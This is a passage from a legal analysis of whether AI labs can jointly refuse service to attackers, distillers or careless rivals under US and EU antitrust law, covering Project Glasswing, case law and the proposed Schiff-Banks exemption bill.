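Just Security also points out that if several labs have comparable models, a distiller may need access to only one of them. Restricting access may then achieve little unless rivals do the same. That is a good practical reason to coordinate, but it would also help a plaintiff, because a court could treat it as a plus factor pointing to an agreement. Meserole speaks for the industry, and the article's writers support a bill to protect this kind of cooperation, so both have some reason to emphasise the legal obstacles.

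### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike, so they could find and fix flaws in critical systems.

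Madhavi Singh argues in the Stigler Center's ProMarket that the consortium could be a joint refusal to deal and might even be illegal per se. Google can secure its browser before competing browser makers get the same help, and CrowdStrike gains a similar advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also left out, and it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies counted as critical. Singh worries that security could become a pretext. She notes that OpenAI once withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms never materialised.

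Anthropic could reply that it is one supplier and chose its own partners, which *Colgate* generally allows. A contract between Anthropic and a bank that uses its model is vertical, so it would fall outside the per se category under *NYNEX*. Singh refers to a "collective decision to exclude" outsiders, but gives no example of partners voting on who could join or asking Anthropic to keep a competitor out. Such evidence would change the case considerably. Google, for instance, develops models that compete with Anthropic's, so an agreement between the two to exclude OpenAI would be horizontal.

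Singh's argument is stronger when applied to what the partners do among themselves. They share security information and best practices, and some of them compete with one another. If they agreed not to tell other firms what they learned, the single-supplier reply would not cover that agreement. A court would still probably apply the rule of reason, because a group that repairs widely used software plausibly offers a benefit. The court would ask whether outsiders needed the information to compete and how long they had to wait for it.

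### Four untested arrangements

No court has ruled on any of the arrangements below, so the answers are drawn by analogy from the older cases. The labs' market power matters for most of these arrangements, and it depends on how a court defines the market. In August 2025 Musk's companies alleged that OpenAI had 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. The figure is an opponent's claim in litigation and is more than a year old.

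In a market limited to the most capable models, the leading labs acting together would probably have market power. They would have less if the market included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that these models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Many businesses could tolerate that lag, but a company trying to compete with the leading labs might not be able to.

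**Each lab bans an account after a shared warning.** One lab finds that a customer has used its model to plan cyberattacks and sends the account's details to the other labs. Each of them checks its own records and separately decides to close the customer's account. The labs have a horizontal agreement to exchange warnings, but no agreement to refuse service to anyone. The customer, which does not compete with the labs, may lose access to every leading model. Because each lab made its own decision, a court would probably find no joint refusal to deal, however much market power the labs had.

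The customer could still challenge the exchange of warnings under the rule of reason, but would struggle to show that the exchange harmed competition. Each lab would be wise to record its own reasons and avoid telling the others what it decided. The factors in *Burtch* told one another their decisions and still won, but a plaintiff could try to present such a report as a promise. The labs' defense would also be stronger if they sometimes reached different conclusions, as the factors did.

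**All the labs ban anyone whom one of them has banned.** This is plainly a horizontal agreement to refuse to deal. The typical target is still a customer rather than a competitor, but it now loses access to all the labs' models, even if the lab that first banned it made a mistake. The other labs have given up the independent judgement that protected the cement makers. If the agreement covers every leading lab, they are likely to have substantial combined market power, at least over customers who cannot make do with an open-weight model.

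Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the rule of reason probably applies, though a judge who read *Klor's* literally could disagree. The labs would still have some difficulty under that rule, because the customer would argue that shared warnings achieve most of the same protection with less restraint. In response, the labs would need evidence that attackers move between them faster than staff can review a warning. Such evidence would better support a short automatic suspension while each lab decides for itself than a permanent ban.

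**The labs deny their models to a rival with poor safeguards.** Suppose a smaller developer uses the leading labs' models to write code and power some of its products, but releases its own models with hardly any protection against misuse. The labs agree to cut it off until it improves its safeguards. The agreement is horizontal and its target is a competitor, which brings it much closer to the dressmakers' boycott. The labs' market power would also count heavily against them, because the developer could not find equally good models elsewhere.

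The labs' best argument against per se treatment may be that the developer does not need their models to compete. A company that trains its own models might be able to compete without them, but one that sells a coding tool built on them could go out of business. The labs could also say that they were protecting the public, but a court may not accept safety as a justification, and the labs would all profit from the rival's difficulties. The risk of per se illegality is therefore serious. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the labs would have to explain why each could not set its own conditions for access.

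An AI company acting alone can generally exclude others now. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy proposal, cites a report that Anthropic had cracked down on rivals' unauthorised use of its Claude models. The proposal would stop providers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers on price, speed or quality. A lab could still argue that a developer with poor safeguards was not similar to its other customers.

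**The labs press a cloud provider to drop the rival.** They threaten to take their business elsewhere unless the provider stops serving the careless developer. The labs have a horizontal agreement with one another, and the provider's consent adds a vertical one. The target, a competitor, loses the computing power it needs to train and run its models. If the labs are among the provider's largest customers, they have power as buyers as well as sellers.

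If several AI companies together pressure a cloud provider to cut off a competing developer, their arrangement is the one most likely to be illegal per se. In *Klor's*, appliance manufacturers cut off a shop under pressure from only one large competitor. The developer might reduce its loss by switching to another cloud provider, but *Klor's* treated the availability of other shops as irrelevant.

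*NYNEX* would ordinarily protect a single lab that did this. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California recently dismissed an antitrust claim about another vertical arrangement. ChatGPT users had claimed that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and also develop AI models. If one lab persuaded Google to drop a rival that competed with both of them, the rival could argue that the agreement was horizontal.

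The labs have safer ways to raise the problem. Each could separately report a breach of the provider's rules and let the provider decide how to respond. They could also jointly petition the government to act, which antitrust law generally protects.

### Excluded foreign firms

Chinese labs are the most likely targets of a joint refusal over distillation. White House science official Michael Kratsios has said that one of them, Moonshot AI, distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. Foreign companies can sue under the Sherman Act, but the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 limits their claims. It exempts export trade and wholly foreign trade from the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on the business of an American exporter. That effect must also give rise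 to the plaintiff's claim. The ordinary Sherman Act rules still apply to conduct that itself involves imports.

The Supreme Court applied these limits in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), a case about a worldwide vitamin cartel. Foreign buyers who overpaid abroad could not base their claims on the cartel's price increases in America if their own losses were independent of those increases. If a Chinese lab lost access to American models and then sold fewer subscriptions in China, its claim would probably fail for the same reason.

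A Chinese lab would have a better claim for lost sales to American customers, because its loss would be closely connected to their reduced choice. But the Ninth Circuit reads "direct" strictly. In *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004), an agreement kept an Israeli company from selling certain tomato seeds in North America. The government argued that this could deprive Americans of better tomatoes, but the court thought a possible delay in innovation was too uncertain to be a direct effect. A court might also find the effect too uncertain if the lab complained that the boycott had delayed its next model.

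The statute gives the labs much less protection if the boycott's effects fall within the United States. An American start-up that lost access in the same boycott could still sue, and the Justice Department could act if the boycott directly harmed American buyers. The statute also does not prevent China or the European Union from applying their own competition laws.

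## Proposals to make safety cooperation lawful

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) is one of the longest studies of how AI companies could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. It examines fourteen forms of cooperation under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It does not analyse the US rule on boycotts, but it still matters to American labs because Article 101 can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

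Some of the fourteen are promises about the distant future. In its "Assist Clause", for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Labs could adopt others now, such as exchanging information, paying outsiders who report safety problems and agreeing on common standards. The main risks are that competitors will agree to compete less or will exchange commercially sensitive information.

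Hua and Belfield thought that fairly easy precautions could reduce both risks. The simplest is for each company to act alone. Article 101 probably wouldn't apply to a company that slows its own research, but it could apply if the company discussed the timing with the leading lab. If labs need their work checked, an independent auditor can do it and pass on only sanitised results.

### Exclusion under European law

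The study's section on standards deals most directly with exclusion. A standard that most of an industry will adopt is legally safest if members remain free to depart from it and all affected competitors can take part fairly in writing it. The process should also be transparent, and the standard should be available to anyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standards body may insist on technical competence, but Hua and Belfield consider it clearly discriminatory to keep out new entrants or companies active in certain countries. A vague or unpublished standard can also shut competitors out, because they cannot tell how to comply. Leading labs would create this problem if they wrote their safety requirements in private and then refused to deal with a smaller developer for failing to meet them.

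Hua and Belfield worry more about rules that forbid companies to publish dangerous research or release a product. Such a rule could restrict competition "by object", roughly the European equivalent of per se illegality. Companies could also skew the rule against a rival, since the line between dangerous and harmless research is unclear. They recommend less restrictive measures where those would work, such as publishing a redacted version or sharing the research with a trusted group.

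European law leaves more room for a safety defence than US law. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition, consumers share in them, the restrictions are indispensable and some competition remains. The European Commission generally counts safety among those benefits. Labs would still have to show that keeping research from malicious actors helped consumers enough to justify the restriction. Hua and Belfield expect this to be harder than defending a standard for the battery life of fire alarms, where the benefit is easy to measure. A US court that followed the engineers' case might never weigh the benefit at all. The study's advice on fair procedure is therefore more reliable for American labs than its arguments about safety.

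### The gap in the American research

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, asks similar questions about US law. He analyzes antitrust risks under four headings, none of which is about boycotts: output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation (competitors dividing up customers or territories) and the exchange of competitively sensitive information.

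This omission probably reflects the kinds of cooperation he discusses, in which labs test one another's models, report accidents, share computing power or pause development when a model proves dangerous. These activities mostly concern how labs build their own models, whereas a boycott concerns whom they serve. The omission matters because his proposals for reform are based on the same activities, and a law designed to let labs test models together would not necessarily let them jointly ban a customer.

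### What the existing routes protect against

In a business review letter, the Justice Department responds to a request by stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the department could encourage labs to request these letters. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but a banned customer or a state attorney general could still sue. Just Security adds that both procedures often take months. That is far too slow for a decision about one attacker, though labs could ask in advance about a standing procedure for sharing warnings.

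New agency guidelines would help more companies at once, including start-ups that cannot afford a long legal review. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they relied on outdated policy statements and had fallen behind the law. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and RAND and several other organisations urged them to address AI security. But guidelines describe how the agencies intend to enforce the law, so a court hearing a private lawsuit may find them persuasive but does not have to follow them.

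The National Cooperative Research and Production Act affects private suits by requiring courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the venture's members have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. Joint safety testing could qualify, because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research. A Just Security article questions whether the notification procedure suits quick, informal work between researchers, who often have no formal contract.

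The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, as long as they are temporary, transparent and open to review. A joint ban on a customer would probably be excluded as well, since the Act does not generally protect agreements about how members market or supply their products.

A government mandate would remove the need for an agreement between labs. If the law required every lab to refuse a certain kind of customer, each could comply separately, and a rejected customer would have little basis for a claim under Section 1. The government has already restricted access to AI models in a similar way, by placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days.

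A government request offers much less protection. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which was lawful because it acted alone. If several labs agreed with each other to follow such a request, they could still be sued. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme would not have given the oil companies immunity.

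### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Congress has already addressed a similar problem with an antitrust safe harbour, a statutory rule that shields defined conduct from liability. In the early 2010s, some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC jointly stated that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. The Act exempts private companies from antitrust liability when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange certain information about cyber threats or help one another deal with them. Companies can use the exemption as a defence against private plaintiffs, which they could not do with the agencies' statement.

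Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers certain exchanges between AI labs. A warning about a customer using a model to break into networks would be close to what Congress intended the Act to cover, but a warning about someone designing a biological weapon would not be. Just Security argues that new legislation is needed for risks like biological weapons.

The 2015 Act expressly does not permit boycotts, price-fixing, market allocation or the exchange of customer lists, among other practices. Its protection is also less secure because the Act is not permanent. MeriTalk reported that it was due to expire on 30 January 2026 after a temporary extension, although the sponsors of the AI bill have since described sharing information about cyber threats as lawful under current law.

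### The Schiff-Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to extend this approach to AI. On 23 July 2026, they introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which covers six kinds of AI security risk. These include the theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with making biological and other weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to control an AI system.

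The bill contains two exemptions from antitrust law. Section 3(a)(1) would let companies exchange information or assistance to deal with one of the six risks. Section 3(a)(2) would let them make agreements that reduce a risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. Before acting on such an agreement, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

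Both exemptions would apply in private suits. They would also cover state antitrust laws consistent with the federal ones, because the bill borrows the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust laws. But a company relying on either exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct serving another purpose. A company that received information would also need reasonable internal controls on how its staff used it. Even if the companies proved all this, the Justice Department could obtain an injunction by showing that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall.

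Nine representatives from both parties introduced the U.S. House's version (2026) on the same day, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. As of August, FastDemocracy (2026), a service that tracks legislation, listed no later action. The sponsors had also tried to use the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

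### Whether the bill would permit a joint ban

The information-sharing exemption would protect labs that warned one another about a customer planning cyberattacks and then decided separately what to do, but it would not protect a promise to ban that customer. Under Section 3(d)(1), the exemption does not permit "boycotting", price-fixing, market allocation and some other practices. That limit does not mention the separate exemption for agreements in Section 3(a)(2).

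Labs could therefore argue that a joint ban is an agreement to limit the "use" of AI. The wording fits reasonably well, because a banned customer can no longer use the models. Labs could also point to the 2015 Act, whose limit on boycotts applies to the whole statute. A court might infer that the drafters of the new bill chose a narrower limit on purpose.

Supporters of the bill already expect it to allow some exclusion. Just Security gives the example of several labs limiting the first release of their most capable models to trusted partners, to make it harder for Chinese companies to distil them. Such an agreement would also exclude thousands of harmless businesses, so it would be strange if labs could not agree to refuse a known attacker.

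There are also good arguments against reading "use" to cover boycotts. Most of the words around it describe stages in a model's life, such as training, testing and release, so limiting "use" could mean restricting what anybody may do with a model, for instance by blocking requests about dangerous viruses, rather than choosing who may have an account. Courts also tend to read exemptions from antitrust law narrowly. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the sponsors' summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts under "What Stays Illegal" without distinguishing between the two exemptions. A judge who looked only at the statute's text might give the summary little weight, but it suggests that the sponsors did not mean to legalise boycotts.

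An earlier draft may explain the gap. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the defence bill (*Congressional Record*, 2026). It allowed companies to exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay or limit, but did not expressly exempt the agreement itself. The new bill added that exemption ten days later. The restriction on boycotts applied only to ordinary information sharing in both versions, so the gap became more important when the drafters widened the exemption for coordination. They may have intended this, or simply kept the old restriction.

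A joint ban on a known attacker would have a plausible but uncertain defence under the bill. The bill's requirement of advance notice would be awkward in an emergency, although labs might be able to notify the department of a standing procedure before they needed it. A ban on a rival with poor safeguards would be much harder to defend, because the labs would have to prove that gaining the rival's business was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose.

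The bill would also keep the notice confidential, so an excluded company could not get it from the department through a freedom of information request. Congress could remove most of the doubt by applying the boycott limit to both exemptions, or by stating when labs may jointly suspend an account.

### The dispute over an exemption

The main argument for the bill is that legal uncertainty discourages cooperation. A Just Security article, whose writers gave the bill's sponsors input on its text, argues that a lab's lawyers cannot confidently let researchers call their counterparts at another company, even if the conversation would probably be lawful. A clear exemption would let the lawyers decide faster. The article argues that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. It also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, so the labs might not cooperate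 much more even if the bill passed.

Federal officials have been suspicious of AI companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means that established companies are building barriers against competitors.

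A company could sincerely want both regulation and an exemption, for example because it expects regulation to take years. But the officials' suspicion is reasonable when an agreement excludes a competitor.

The government does support some cooperation, however. The administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, before he became FTC chair, and Felstead thinks the agency may be willing to write new ones. Officials might therefore accept the information-sharing exemption more readily than the one for agreements to slow down.

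The labs' positions also differ. Google supports the bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not need an exemption to begin. Altman is probably right if the first steps are published standards and shared warnings rather than binding promises. But OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has previously suggested that antitrust concerns were holding back cooperation on security.

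The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A third preferred direct regulation of AI because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

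The expert who worried about obsolete rules also thought that the engineers' case might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. If so, agency guidance could not solve the problem, because an agency cannot change what a court may consider. Guidance would help most when companies exchange warnings. For a joint ban, the main obstacle is Supreme Court case law, which only the Court or Congress can change.
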